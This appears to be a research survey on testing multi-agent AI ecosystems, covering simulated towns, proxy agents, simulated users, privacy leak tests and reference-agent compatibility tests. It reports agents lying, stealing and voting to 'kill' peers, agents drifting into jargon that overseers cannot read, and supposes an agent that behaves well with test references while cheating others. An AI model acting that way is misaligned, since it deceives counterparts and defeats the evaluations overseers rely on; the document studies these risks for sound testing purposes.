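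The researchers ran each of the five set-ups "several times", without saying how many, and their figures come from one representative run of each. They write that the broad pattern held across runs while the numbers varied, and that their observations illustrate what can happen but don't establish causes.

Press reports disagree about the number of worlds in Emergence World 2, which the company released in September 2026. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports eight, each with ten agents and meant to last 16 days. Seven ran on a single model each (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max), and the eighth ran on a mixture. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports seven, probably because it leaves out the mixed world. Neither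 article gives the number of runs per world.

This time the researchers staged shocks, including phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, Barkley reports, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The agents also developed their own jargon. La Nación reports that the researchers couldn't understand up to about 55 per cent of messages in the Gemini world and 50 per cent in the GPT world, but rarely more than 5 per cent in the Qwen and Mistral worlds. Unintelligible messages make it harder to judge a simulation by reading its logs.

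The Grok world died out on the fourth day, as it did in the first experiment, even though it now used a newer model. This could reflect a lasting trait of Grok models or how quickly the simulation drains agents' energy.

Emergence AI has a commercial interest in these results. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Verdict that guardrails inside the models will never be enough and called for a separate safety layer based on formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system obeys stated rules. The company announced the first study in *EMERGENCE WORLD*, on a page that also advertises "verified, governed AI agents". The study didn't test a separate safety layer, because all five towns had the same safeguards. The company released its prompts and logs, so outsiders can check the counts.

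### Does mixing models change the outcome?

Roytburg and Ippolito offer better evidence on mixing models, because they ran 214 simulations. Their agents posted and commented on a simulated social network, playing characters taken from Moltbook, a real network for AI agents. They used five medium-sized open models from different providers: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Mistral's Magistral Small, Qwen3, GLM-4 and Gemma 4. They did 100 runs with two models and 20 agents, 90 with three models and 30 agents, and 24 with four models and 40 agents.

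To prevent one model from winning attention just by posting more, the software temporarily stopped a model's agents from posting when their share of all posts grew too large. The researchers then compared the comments each model received with what random mixing would produce:

H = (observed share of comments ÷ expected share) − 1

An H of 0 means that a model gets as many comments as chance predicts, and an H of 1 means twice as many.

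Roytburg and Ippolito found that gpt-oss drew the most comments in 94 per cent of the two- and three-model runs that included it. Its H was 0.48 with three models and 0.93 with four. Magistral drew less attention, and its H fell from −0.25 to −0.70. The same character received 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss and 8.9 when it ran on Magistral.

The model explained 10.2 per cent of the variation in comments per post when two models took part, 15.6 per cent with three and 31.7 per cent with four. The share that the character explained fell from 8.6 to 5.6 per cent. Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that a model's influence grows with the number of models, but the networks also grew from 20 to 40 agents, and the four-model runs excluded Gemma and used only two random starting configurations. The results also depended heavily on which models took part, since leaving out every two-model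 run with Magistral raised the model's share from 10.2 to 25.2 per cent.

In both this study and Emergence World, an agent's model predicted its conduct better than its role did. In the mixed town, Kade broke the rules in 0.07 per cent of its actions when it ran on Claude, against 3.6 per cent for the same role in the all-Grok town. The two studies' results on mixing models are less consistent. On the social network, gpt-oss attracted attention and Magistral repelled it in every size of mixture, and only the strength of the effect changed. In the simulated town, Grok agents behaved quite differently when they shared the town with other models. But the studies measured different behaviour, attracting comments in one and committing crimes in the other, and Roytburg and Ippolito compared mixtures with other mixtures, not with single-model networks.

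Even so, a simulation that runs on one model can't reveal an effect like that of gpt-oss, because its agents have no other model to prefer. In the towel market, a merchant might win orders only because shopping agents respond well to the way its sales agent writes. A tester can check this by giving the sales agent's model to a different merchant and seeing whether that merchant then wins the orders.

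### What a common scaffold leaves out

A tester who rents the providers' models doesn't get most of what the providers built around them. Provider A may have given its agent standing instructions to ask the hotel chain before spending more than $200, or to prefer merchants that pay A a commission. A tester who doesn't know about these instructions will simulate an agent that spends without asking and doesn't favour those merchants.

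Provider A may also have fine-tuned its model (trained it further on its own data), which can change the outcome. In Hammond and colleagues' driving experiment, the drivers rarely failed without fine-tuning, so a tester who rented the ordinary GPT-3.5 would have missed the problem.

Many products also send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. If provider A handles towel orders with its cheapest model, a simulation built on A's best model may miss the errors that matter. The simulation also lacks the hotel chain's history. An agent that remembers a late delivery may avoid that merchant even when it offers the lowest price.

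An agent's results can depend heavily on what surrounds the model. In Magentic Marketplace, changing only the length of the list of search results cut Claude Sonnet 4's result by 65.4 per cent and GPT-4o's by 4.3 per cent. The researchers changed the market's search tool, but a provider's scaffold could have a similar effect by shortening the list before the model sees it. The same change in a scaffold could therefore matter much more for one provider than for another.

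Begin and colleagues found a smaller effect from giving copies of one model different roles. By their formula, ten copies were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters without the roles and 2.0 with them. On the simulated social network, the character described in the instructions also mattered less than the model. None of these experiments replaced one complete commercial scaffold with another, so they don't show how much a simulation built from rented models would differ from the real agents.

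A tester can at least find out whether a result depends on the scaffold by running the simulation with several scaffolds. For example, the preference for the first offer may depend on the scaffold. The basic one in Magentic Marketplace lets an agent pay as soon as an offer arrives, while another might collect offers for a minute and show them to the model together in random order. If the preference disappears with the second scaffold, it depended on the first, and the tester can't assume that provider A's agent has the same weakness. Imitating a particular provider's agent more closely requires observing that agent, which is a separate method.

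### Model updates and the cost of repeats

A rented model can change without notice. Akkil and colleagues called their models by names including "claude-sonnet-4-6@default" and "gemini-3-flash-preview". Neither name contains a date, so a provider could switch to a newer version without the tester changing any code. If this happened halfway through a 15-day run, it could look like a gradual change in the agents' behaviour. Testers should choose a dated version where one is on sale, and send the model the same short set of questions before, during and after the experiment. Even dated versions can be retired, and Akkil and colleagues warn that anyone repeating their study may have to use a retired model's closest successor.

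Open models avoid this problem, because downloaded weights don't change. Roytburg and Ippolito's five models will be the same in ten years. But nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a tester may learn less about the agents in use from a simulation built on open models.

Cost pushes testers in the same direction. The mixed town produced roughly 17,000 actions, based on the paper's counts and rates. If each action took one model call containing 10,000 tokens of instructions, memories and recent events, one run would process about 170 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a run would cost $170, and 20 runs of all five towns would cost about $17,000 if the other towns were equally busy. At $5 per million, the total would be $85,000. Each run also takes 15 days in real time, so 20 runs of one town would take 300 days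 unless they ran in parallel.

Akkil and colleagues chose the "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions of three of their four models to save money, and they note that the providers' best models might behave differently. A tester on a tight budget could use cheap models to search for conditions that cause trouble, then repeat the worst cases with the models providers are most likely to use. This approach will miss any failure that affects only the expensive models. In Magentic Marketplace, a tester who tried the long list of search results only on GPT-4o would have seen welfare fall by 4.3 per cent and might never have run the test on Claude Sonnet 4.

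## Imitating closed agents and their users

A tester who wants provider A's own shopping agent in the simulation, and not just the model behind it, can try to build a proxy agent that imitates the agent. The tester records what A's agent does, fits a cheaper system to the records and runs that system in its place.

The Cooperative AI Foundation wants proxies for a different reason: to ease the trade-off between scale and fidelity. Simulating a thousand shopping agents with the best models may cost too much, but cruder agents may not behave like any on the market. The foundation's call for proposals suggests using smaller, distilled models, which are trained to reproduce the outputs of larger ones, as "faithful proxies for frontier agents".

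### How to make a proxy

An imitation is built from interaction traces, each a record of the agents' messages and actions in one encounter. A tester can collect traces by subscribing to A's agent, giving it shopping tasks and recording what it does. Opening a shop on the marketplace gives more control, because the tester can raise a price by a dollar or delay a reply and see how A's agent reacts.

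*RevengeBench* (2026) tested whether language models could reconstruct hidden programs from the programs' behaviour. The models recovered a substantial part of that behaviour just by studying records of it. Running their own experiments helped only when they could identify what they were unsure about and design a test for it. But the targets were ordinary programs, which are probably easier to reconstruct than a shopping agent that uses a language model.

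The simplest proxy is a rented model prompted with examples of past behaviour to continue in the same way. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) tests this on data from human sellers in an auction. Each of 40 model-run agents was given 30 rounds of one person's decisions and then generated the next 30. Agents without examples set their reserve prices (the lowest they would accept) within a narrow range, but adding examples recovered much of the human spread. With examples, the distance between an agent's price distribution and that of the person it imitated averaged 0.31, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

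A tester with more traces can fine-tune a small model on them, or build a proxy that doesn't use a language model. *GenWorld* (2026) describes asking a large model for the same decision many times and storing the frequencies of its answers in a table for the simulation to use. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, replaced each agent with a formula of 2 to 12 parameters, fitted to between a few hundred and a few thousand decisions. Three thousand decisions from a DeepSeek model cost $0.44. Such a formula can simulate choosing a merchant but not haggling with one. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes a proxy that keeps the agent's free-form text without running a language model.

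Finally, the tester compares the proxy with the real agent on encounters that weren't used to fit the proxy. It's best to set aside whole merchants or kinds of purchase, since two steps from the same negotiation are too similar for one to be a fair test of the other. The tester should also run the real agent twice on the same tasks. If A's agent repeats its own choice only nine times in ten, a proxy that agrees with it nine times in ten is about as close as a second copy of the agent would be.

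### How small errors add up

Suppose the proxy takes the same action as A's agent in 98 per cent of steps, and an encounter has 50 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step matches is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so nearly two encounters in three contain at least one deviation. To match 90 per cent of whole encounters, the proxy would need to get 99.8 per cent of steps right.

Real errors may not be independent. If a proxy matches 98 per cent of steps in 50-step encounters, it makes an average of one error per encounter. Those errors could all fall in the tenth of encounters that involve a refund, in which case the other 90 per cent would match completely. But if the proxy gets exactly one step wrong every time, such as the delivery date, no encounter would match completely. Testers should therefore report the share of whole encounters that match as well as the share of steps.

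One error can also cause others. The traces show only situations that the real agent got into, so once the proxy accepts an offer that A's agent would have refused, it faces a situation for which it has no examples. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) cites a classic result by Ross and colleagues that, with an error rate of ε per step, the total error over T steps can grow in proportion to εT² rather than εT. In the example, isolated mistakes would spoil an average of one of the 50 steps. If the first mistake spoils every later step, the average is about 19.

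The usual remedy is to run the proxy, find out what the real agent would do in the situations the proxy reaches, and refit the proxy. With a closed agent, this works only if the tester can recreate those situations from outside, for instance by sending A's agent the same messages from the same merchant.

Published imitations fall well short of 98 per cent. *MAGA* (2026) distilled several specialist agents, each operating the screens of one kind of device or platform, into a single model. In 900 single-step tasks, 61.5 per cent of the model's actions matched those of the relevant specialist. At that rate, ten independent steps would all match less than 1 per cent of the time. A further 3 per cent of its actions matched no specialist but were correct. Such actions are welcome in a product, but in a simulation of the towel market they would be errors if A's agent would never take them.

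*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small coding model trained on Claude's recorded work. Both had the same actions available, but the small model shared only about a fifth of Claude's "tool signatures", a measure of how an agent uses its tools, and its choices were less varied. Its developers presumably wanted it to fix software rather than copy Claude faithfully, so a proxy built to imitate Claude might match it more closely.

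### Matching actions and matching the market

Someone testing an ecosystem mostly cares about prices, orders and failures across the whole market. Proxies can reproduce these correctly even if their individual actions are wrong. Suppose 100 shoppers divide equally between two merchants, and every proxy picks the merchant that its shopper didn't. Each merchant's total sales are still correct, even though every proxy chose the wrong merchant.

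It is more dangerous when a proxy matches an agent's actions but fails to reproduce the market's behavior. Suppose a seller's agent holds its price in 49 rounds out of 50 and undercuts its rivals in the other one. A proxy that never undercuts matches 98 per cent of the agent's actions. But those rare price cuts may stop the sellers from keeping prices high, so a market full of these proxies could show lasting collusion where the real market has none.

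Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found that agents partly reproduced the overall pattern of cooperation in a human group without reproducing how individuals behaved. They repeated an experiment in which people on a network chose, round after round, whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Of nine open models, they picked the one whose overall cooperation came closest to the human level. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off among both people and agents. But on a regular grid, individual cooperation rates varied more among people (standard deviation 0.170) than among agents (0.069), and the agents reacted differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Even with the closest-fitting model, the average rates differed, at 37 per cent for people and 29 per cent for the agents.

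Proxies for language models have done better on simpler choices. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to predict whether an agent would agree, disagree or stay neutral after hearing another agent's opinion. They simulated 10,000 connected agents, with the neural network replacing 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the language model's decisions. Opinions followed nearly the same course each time. A proxy for a shopping agent has many more ways to differ from the original, because it has to imitate how the agent searches, haggles and pays.

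*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) uses 9,455 published runs, in which 32 agents revised their opinions over eight rounds, to test how accuracy in predicting individual agents relates to accuracy in predicting the group. Adding the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 settings. It also improved forecasts of the group on new questions overall, but the size of the gain depended on the setting. Better predictions of individuals lower the maximum possible error for the group, but the actual error can be anywhere below that maximum, so a tester has to check the group's outcome directly.

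The check must use an outcome that a bad proxy would get wrong. Researchers had cited EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language models play the households, for reproducing Okun's law, a link between unemployment and output. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin replaced them with households that chose whether to work by coin toss, and the link became stronger (a correlation of −0.998, against the published −0.918). In the towel market, total spending might match simply because every simulated shopper has the same $600.

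### When deviations wash out

Errors tend to cancel if they point in different directions. If 10,000 proxies each misjudge an acceptable price by about $2, some too high and some too low at random, their average is off by about 2 cents. If they all guess $2 too low, the average is off by $2 no matter how many proxies there are.

Itkin found that the result also depends on what each agent sees. The method in effect replaces the population with one average agent. When every agent reacts to the same market-wide figure, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of agents, N, grows. When separate groups see different figures, the error stops shrinking. Modelling each group separately fixed this in 12 of 13 sets of decisions from five companies' models. The marketplace's public price list would be a shared figure, while personalised search results would divide shoppers into groups.

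Averaging also fails when agents react abruptly. Suppose each agent buys towels only if they cost $15 or less. If all the agents see a price of $14, they all buy. If half see $12 and half see $16, only half buy, although the average price is the same.

Over time, the market can reduce an error or magnify it. Suppose each round adds an error of at most ε, and the market multiplies any earlier error by at most L. After T rounds, the error can't exceed

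ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)

If ε is 1 cent and competition halves earlier errors (L = 0.5), the total error always stays below 2 cents. If earlier errors persist (L = 1), it can reach 50 cents after 50 rounds. If each error leads to one that is 10 per cent larger (L = 1.1), the limit after 50 rounds is more than $11, which is too loose to be useful for towels that cost $15. Unfortunately, testers are often looking for this kind of runaway process, such as a rush to one merchant.

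*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that simulated agents may converge on the typical behavior of the model that runs them, producing agreement that doesn't exist in the real population.

### Where imitation fails

A proxy will probably not reproduce behaviour that is missing from its traces. If A's agent never pays twice in 300 recorded encounters, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a marketplace with 100,000 orders a day would have 1,000 double payments a day, while the simulation would have none. A tester can look for rare behaviour by sending A's agent corrupted messages or late replies. The tester can also add a suspected behaviour to the proxy by hand, at several assumed rates, to see at which rate the market stops working.

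If a tester copies all four providers' agents onto one small model, the proxies will share that model's weaknesses and resemble each other more than the originals do. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) examines this effect of distillation in 18 models from eight providers, and describes agents that picked up a teacher's long-winded reasoning and needless tool calls. Using a different base model for each proxy would reduce the problem. The tester can also compare how often two proxies make the same mistake with how often the two real agents do.

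A proxy goes out of date when the provider updates its agent. *APS* (2026) notes that a learned substitute generally needs new examples and retraining when the model, instruction format or population changes. Such changes can have large effects. In Itkin's copy of EconAgent, the correlation between unemployment and inflation was −0.43 when a DeepSeek model answered directly and −0.73 when it reasoned first. If A's scaffold starts asking for a reasoning step, the old proxy may no longer be useful. As with a rented model, repeating a fixed set of tests would show when the agent has changed and the proxy needs refitting.

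The provider's terms may forbid imitating its agent. Terms of service for commercial models often ban reverse engineering or using outputs to train competing models. A proxy built only for a safety test may not compete with anything, but the provider may disagree. A prompted proxy involves no training, but copying the agent's behaviour could still break a ban on reverse engineering. Written permission would remove the doubt, but the tester would then depend on the provider's cooperation, which the proxy was meant to avoid.

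### Simulating the people behind the agents

A simulated user is usually a language model with a goal, some facts and sometimes a personality. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a model plays the airline passenger or the shopper. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists real people, replays of recorded human decisions, and fixed rules as the alternatives. A replay shows what a real person did, but it has no answers to questions that person wasn't asked.

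Language models make unrealistic customers partly because companies train them to be good assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) points out that assistants learn to give complete, well-structured answers, while people often make a partial effort and refine their request as they go. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real conversations with a chatbot averaged 4.3 turns. Conversations averaged 7.9 turns when the user was simulated by a model with a persona and a goal, and 3.6 when the model was fine-tuned on real conversations and given no further guidance. In the towel market, a simulated buyer who never loses patience could hide an agent's habit of asking too many questions.

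According to *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a simple classifier could tell real users from simulated ones with 91 to 99.6 per cent accuracy for each of 24 simulators. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A simulator that is easy to recognise can still produce the right test result, so it's more useful to ask whether the agent does as well with real users as with simulated ones.

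### How agents fare with real and simulated users

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulators were more uniform and cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent higher.

These differences can make an agent look better or worse than it is. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so a tester can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending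 on which model played the user. The simulators least accurately represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

The most favourable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which uses 909 conversations between people and language models about maths tutoring and document writing. When the simulators had profiles of the users' backgrounds and writing styles, their ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings. This suggests that such simulators can help rank assistants by quality. The scores themselves may still be wrong, because a simulator that rates every assistant too highly can rank them correctly. Neither task involved spending money or dealing with another company's agent.

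Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, built 7,275 profiles of real users from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. For each user, GPT-4o wrote up to 15 instructions, such as "Frequently repeat words or phrases for emphasis", with examples from that user's messages. GPT-4o then replayed 600 conversations as the user, with and without a profile. Before each replay, the researchers removed any examples in the profile that came from that conversation.

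Another copy of GPT-4o, the model that had written the profiles and played the users, judged whether the simulated and real users matched on five features. The profiles raised the match rate from 24.2 to 45.3 per cent. Technical knowledge matched about 93 per cent of the time with or without them. The average for the other four features (personality, writing style, information sharing and pacing) rose from about 7 to 33 per cent.

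Zhu and colleagues next tested a GPT-4.1 agent on τ-bench with six different models as the user. Adding real profiles lowered its average success from 48.3 to 45.1 per cent on airline tasks and from 68.4 to 64.9 per cent on retail tasks. The choice of user model mattered much more. Without profiles, the agent completed 77.2 per cent of retail tasks when GPT-4o or GPT-5 played the shopper, but only 50.9 per cent with GPT-5-mini. With profiles, the gap between the best and worst results was slightly wider. The experiment compared simulators only with one another, so the lower scores with profiles may not be closer to the agent's scores with real users.

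Models given hand-written instructions to play an angry customer exaggerated the role and even added stage directions such as "sniffling". *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes an alternative that learns a numerical representation of users from their conversations and can use it to simulate both the users in the data and new ones.

Simulated populations may also be too uniform, which makes the agents that serve them look too much alike. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work by Chen in which simulated customers understated the differences between real groups. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes comparing whole sets of conversations on eight features, including length, emotion and errors, which can reveal a lack of variety that no single conversation shows. But the first paper also cites Kirk and colleagues, who found similar slopes for participants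 and their simulated twins. A simulation might therefore predict the effect of a change reasonably well even when it gets the starting level wrong.

A stricter check tests the simulator in conditions absent from its training data. Google Research's *ConvApparel* recorded people shopping with either a good or a bad recommendation agent, trained a simulator only on conversations with the good one, and then had the simulator talk to the bad one. A faithful simulator should express frustration, as the people did. A tester could check a proxy agent in the same way, by fitting it to encounters with honest merchants and seeing whether it reacts to a dishonest one as the real agent does.

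### Invented personal files

Shopping agents also need information about their principals. A tester can invent a file for each principal, with past orders, invoices, addresses and a spending limit, and connect it to the agent's memory and tools. The details should be consistent, because an agent may stop to question an invoice that matches no order. Each private item should also be unique, so that the tester can recognise it wherever it appears.

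Besides checking whether an agent gives away a price on request, a tester can use files like these to check whether it sends a whole invoice when only the postcode is needed, or keeps using data after its principal has told it to delete them. If two invented hotel chains use the same provider, the tester can check whether one chain's prices turn up in the other's negotiations. The tester can also look for leaks that are never put into words, by running the same negotiation many times and changing only the maximum price in the file from $17 to $21. If the agent's opening offers rise too, a merchant could learn to work out the limit from them.

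The simulated user can spoil such a test by volunteering information. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated telecoms customer who opens with "I'm John Smith, by the way." If the simulated hotel buyer reveals the secret price in the same way, the tester can't tell whether the agent would have protected it. The log should therefore record who first revealed each piece of information.

Testers can find some failures only by using real data. An invented person has no history outside the test, so a tester can't find out whether a merchant could identify a real customer by combining an order with public records. The model also can't have memorised an invented person's details during training, as it may have done with a real person's. Real files also contain details that a tester might not think to invent, such as a mention of an employee's illness in an email about towels. An agent might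 also treat obviously fake details less carefully than real ones.

The number of invented secrets that leak also depends on which ones the tester planted and how hard the simulated merchants tried to get them. Comparing two versions of an agent on the same files is therefore safer than estimating a real leak rate, although the version that leaks less in the test could still leak more on real files. Privacy-protected releases of real data could help testers make the files more realistic, but whoever holds the records would have to cooperate.

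## Testing against published reference agents

Reference testing uses provider A's real agent instead of a proxy, but surrounds it with stand-ins for the other agents. A regulator, a standards body or the marketplace operator publishes a small set of fixed agents, the environment they run in and the criterion for passing. Each provider downloads these, runs its own agent against them in private and reports only the result, so rivals never see the agent.

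In the towel market, the published set might include a merchant that treats "Friday" as the dispatch date and another that keeps asking what the buyer usually pays. A provider would test its shopping agent with each merchant, and also alongside copies of that shopping agent. The reference agents should run on a downloaded model so that every provider tests against the same ones.

The main advantage of testing against reference agents is that it requires fewer pairings. Testing every pair among 100 agents, including each agent with its own copy, takes 5,050 pairings. With three references, each agent needs only four, one with each reference and one with its own copy, for a total of 400. The number of pairings a provider has to test also stays the same however many rivals enter the market.

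Regulators already use similar tests. In *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) cite a United Nations regulation that specifies the cut-in manoeuvres an automated lane-keeping system must handle. They also cite a standard for small generators, under which testers check each device separately against the same grid conditions. They call this effective in practice, but it doesn't formally guarantee that the connected system is safe. They ask what a test of this kind would need to provide that guarantee.

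### Why passing is not enough

Li and colleagues start from an arena, which has four parts:

- Π, the agents that could enter the system
- O, the outcomes that an observer can record
- Φ, a rule or simulator that gives the possible outcomes for any line-up of agents
- U, the outcomes that count as unacceptable

A line-up can have any length and can include several copies of one agent. The order matters too, because it determines who plays which role. A set of agents F is compatible if no line-up drawn from it can lead to an unacceptable outcome:

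Φ(a) ∩ U = ∅ for every line-up a drawn from F

The reference agents, which the paper calls the seed (F₀), must form a compatible set. An agent is seed-compatible if adding it to the seed leaves a compatible set, which is what most people would mean by passing the test. The stricter condition is being future-proof, which means that whenever the agent joins a compatible set containing the seed, the enlarged set is still compatible.

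In a simplified version of an example in the paper, two agents can trade only if their clocks agree to within 10 minutes, because otherwise one treats the other's offers as expired. The single reference agent has the exact time. An agent whose clock is 10 minutes fast and one whose clock is 10 minutes slow both pass with the reference, but they can't trade with each other because their clocks differ by 20 minutes. Only an agent with the exact time can trade with every agent that passes.

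Now the regulator adds a second reference, with a clock that is 6 minutes fast. To pass with both, an agent's clock must be between 4 minutes slow and 10 minutes fast, so the passing range shrinks from 20 minutes to 14. But every agent whose clock is between 0 and 6 minutes fast is future-proof, because it is within 10 minutes of every agent that can still pass. If the second reference were 10 minutes fast instead, every agent that passed would be future-proof.

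The same thing happens in any arena. Li and colleagues call a compatible set maximal if no other agent can join it without breaking it. Each maximal set amounts to a convention, such as driving on the left or driving on the right. The agents that pass with the seed are those that belong to at least one maximal set containing it. The future-proof agents belong to all of those sets, and the paper calls this intersection the closure of the seed:

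seed-compatible agents = ⋃ M

future-proof agents = Cl(F₀) = ⋂ M

Here M runs over the maximal compatible sets that contain F₀. Adding a reference rules out the conventions it doesn't fit. With fewer sets left, their union can't grow and their intersection can't shrink. More references therefore make the test harder to pass but can make more agents future-proof.

### A braking example

The paper's first case is a line of vehicles on one lane, all moving at the same speed with the same gap between them. The leader brakes suddenly and the others must stop in time. If a vehicle travels at speed v, reacts after τ seconds and brakes at rate b, it stops after

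vτ + v²/2b

The example below uses the paper's formula with illustrative values that are not from the paper. The speed is 20 m/s and the gap is 20 m.

| Vehicle | Braking rate | Reaction time | Distance while braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 m/s² | 0.2 s | 40 m | 44 m |
| A | 5 m/s² | 0.9 s | 40 m | 58 m |
| B | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 25 m | 35 m |

A following vehicle can use the 20 m gap plus the distance the leader covers while braking. This gives it 60 m behind the reference or A, but only 45 m behind B. The reference needs 44 m to stop and B needs 35 m, so either can follow any of the three. A needs 58 m, so it can follow the reference or a copy of itself, but it crashes when it follows B. Tests against the reference miss this crash because A and B each pass both in front of the reference and behind it.

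Tests against the reference agent missed this because the reference brakes gently and reacts quickly. In those tests, A never followed an agent that stops hard, and B never led one that reacts late.

Li and colleagues derive a test that does give a guarantee in this case, assuming that no vehicle can brake harder than 10 m/s². When the reference follows a copy of itself, it stops 16 m behind the copy. To pass, a new vehicle must stop at least 16 m behind the reference when following it, and the reference must stop at least 16 m behind the new vehicle when the order is reversed. A stops 2 m behind the reference, and the reference stops 1 m behind B, so A and B both fail.

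The regulator can admit one of them by adding it to the references:

| References | Passes without a collision | Future-proof |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | Brakes at up to 8.3 m/s² and stops within 60 m | Brakes at up to 5 m/s² and stops within 44 m |
| Original and B | Brakes at up to 8.3 m/s² and stops within 45 m | Brakes at up to 8 m/s² and stops within 44 m |
| Original and A | Brakes at up to 5.3 m/s² and stops within 60 m | Brakes at up to 5 m/s² and stops within 58 m |

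In every row, a vehicle must also react within one second to follow a copy of itself. The references must be compatible with one another, so the regulator can't add both A and B. It has to choose between allowing vehicles that brake hard and allowing vehicles that react slowly.

### Safe agents that a test must reject

The second case in the paper is a simulated warehouse in which robots cross a grid to reach their goals. They all plan routes the same way and differ only in their yielding zone. A robot stops if another robot is in this zone, which can include any combination of the eight nearby cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible robots. A line-up fails if robots collide or take too long, usually because they are stuck yielding to each other.

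Only 38 of the 256 robots were compatible with copies of themselves. Of these, 18 yielded to the left, 16 to the right and four to both sides. The 38 formed 96 maximal compatible sets, most of them pairs and none larger than five robots. If every provider tested its robot only against its own copies, a mixture of those robots would very probably fail.

The choice of reference robots greatly affected which robots were future-proof. Robot 5 belongs to six maximal sets, and with it as the only reference, no other robot is future-proof. Adding robot 2 as a reference leaves two of the six sets, and only robots 2 and 5 are future-proof. Robot 1 is more selective than robot 2, so adding it instead leaves only one set, and therefore one possible convention. All five robots in that set are future-proof.

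A test can also be too strict. A test that rejects every agent admits no dangerous ones, but it is useless. Li and colleagues define the testing loss as the future-proof agents that a test rejects. Some loss may be unavoidable, because a test can't distinguish between two agents that produce the same outcomes in every run with the references. If only one of them is future-proof, a test that gives a guarantee must reject both.

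How much the tester records therefore matters. In the braking case, the tester can work out each vehicle's reaction time and braking rate from the remaining gaps, so a test with no loss is possible. The warehouse simulation recorded only whether there was a collision or a timeout, so every robot that passes has the same record, with neither. Unless the references settle on a single maximal set, a test based on these records can't safely admit any robot, even a reference. Recording the robots' full paths could help, because they might show which way each one yields.

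For shopping agents, "order completed" is a record of the first kind. If the reference merchant dispatches and delivers towels on the same day, the order succeeds whether the agent took "Friday" to mean the dispatch date or the delivery date. The full interaction trace might show that the agent had told its principal to expect delivery on Friday. Providers should therefore apply the pass criterion to whole traces, which they can do without releasing them.

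### What remains unproven for language-model agents

Li and colleagues cite language-model agents as a motivation for their work, but they tested only vehicles with two parameters and robots with 256 settings. Extending the guarantee to shopping agents raises several problems.

One problem is randomness, because repeated runs can end differently. Reid and colleagues add that small changes in the wording of a prompt can also affect language models. Li and colleagues suggest that Φ could include every outcome above a certain likelihood. Suppose the regulator ignores failures rarer than 1 in 1,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that failures are that rare, a provider would need about 3,000 runs without a failure for each line-up.

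A fixed threshold is also harder for larger groups to meet. If each pair of agents has a 1 in 2,000 chance of botching a deal, every pair passes. But ten agents form 45 pairs, and if failures are independent, the chance that at least one pair botches a deal is about 2.2 per cent, far above the threshold. The paper's definition covers groups of every size, so a regulator would have to limit the size of the group or set an acceptable failure rate per deal.

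The other main problem is that nobody can list every possible shopping agent. The braking formula requires a value for the hardest braking any vehicle could manage, and the warehouse researchers could simulate all 256 robots. Without such limits, a regulator can't work out the maximal sets or the closure. Li and colleagues say there is usually no formula for the closure even for simpler agents, and they leave open how to choose the references.

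An open range could also include agents that recognise the references, behave perfectly with them and cheat everyone else. Software that reads its counterpart's messages could do this, unlike vehicles with only a braking rate and a reaction time. In every run with the references, such an agent would look the same as an honest one, so by the paper's logic a test that gives a guarantee would have to reject both.

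*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents whose behaviour varies between runs, also leaves for future work a theory for deriving guarantees about a chain of agents from tests of each one. Without such a theory, reference tests can find failures in shopping agents, but they can't certify that the agents will work together.

### Melting Pot and Concordia

Researchers have been testing agents against unfamiliar agents since before language-model agents became common. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduced a set of small game worlds from DeepMind for agents that learn by trial and error. Each test places the agents in a world they know with a background population, a group of ready-made agents they have never met.

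The agents under study outnumber the unfamiliar agents in some tests and are the minority in others. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car maker that can't predict whether its cars will be rare or make up most of the traffic. A third kind of test uses only copies of a single agent. The researchers found that training agents to maximise the group's total reward often made them less robust among unfamiliar agents than training each one to maximise its own reward.

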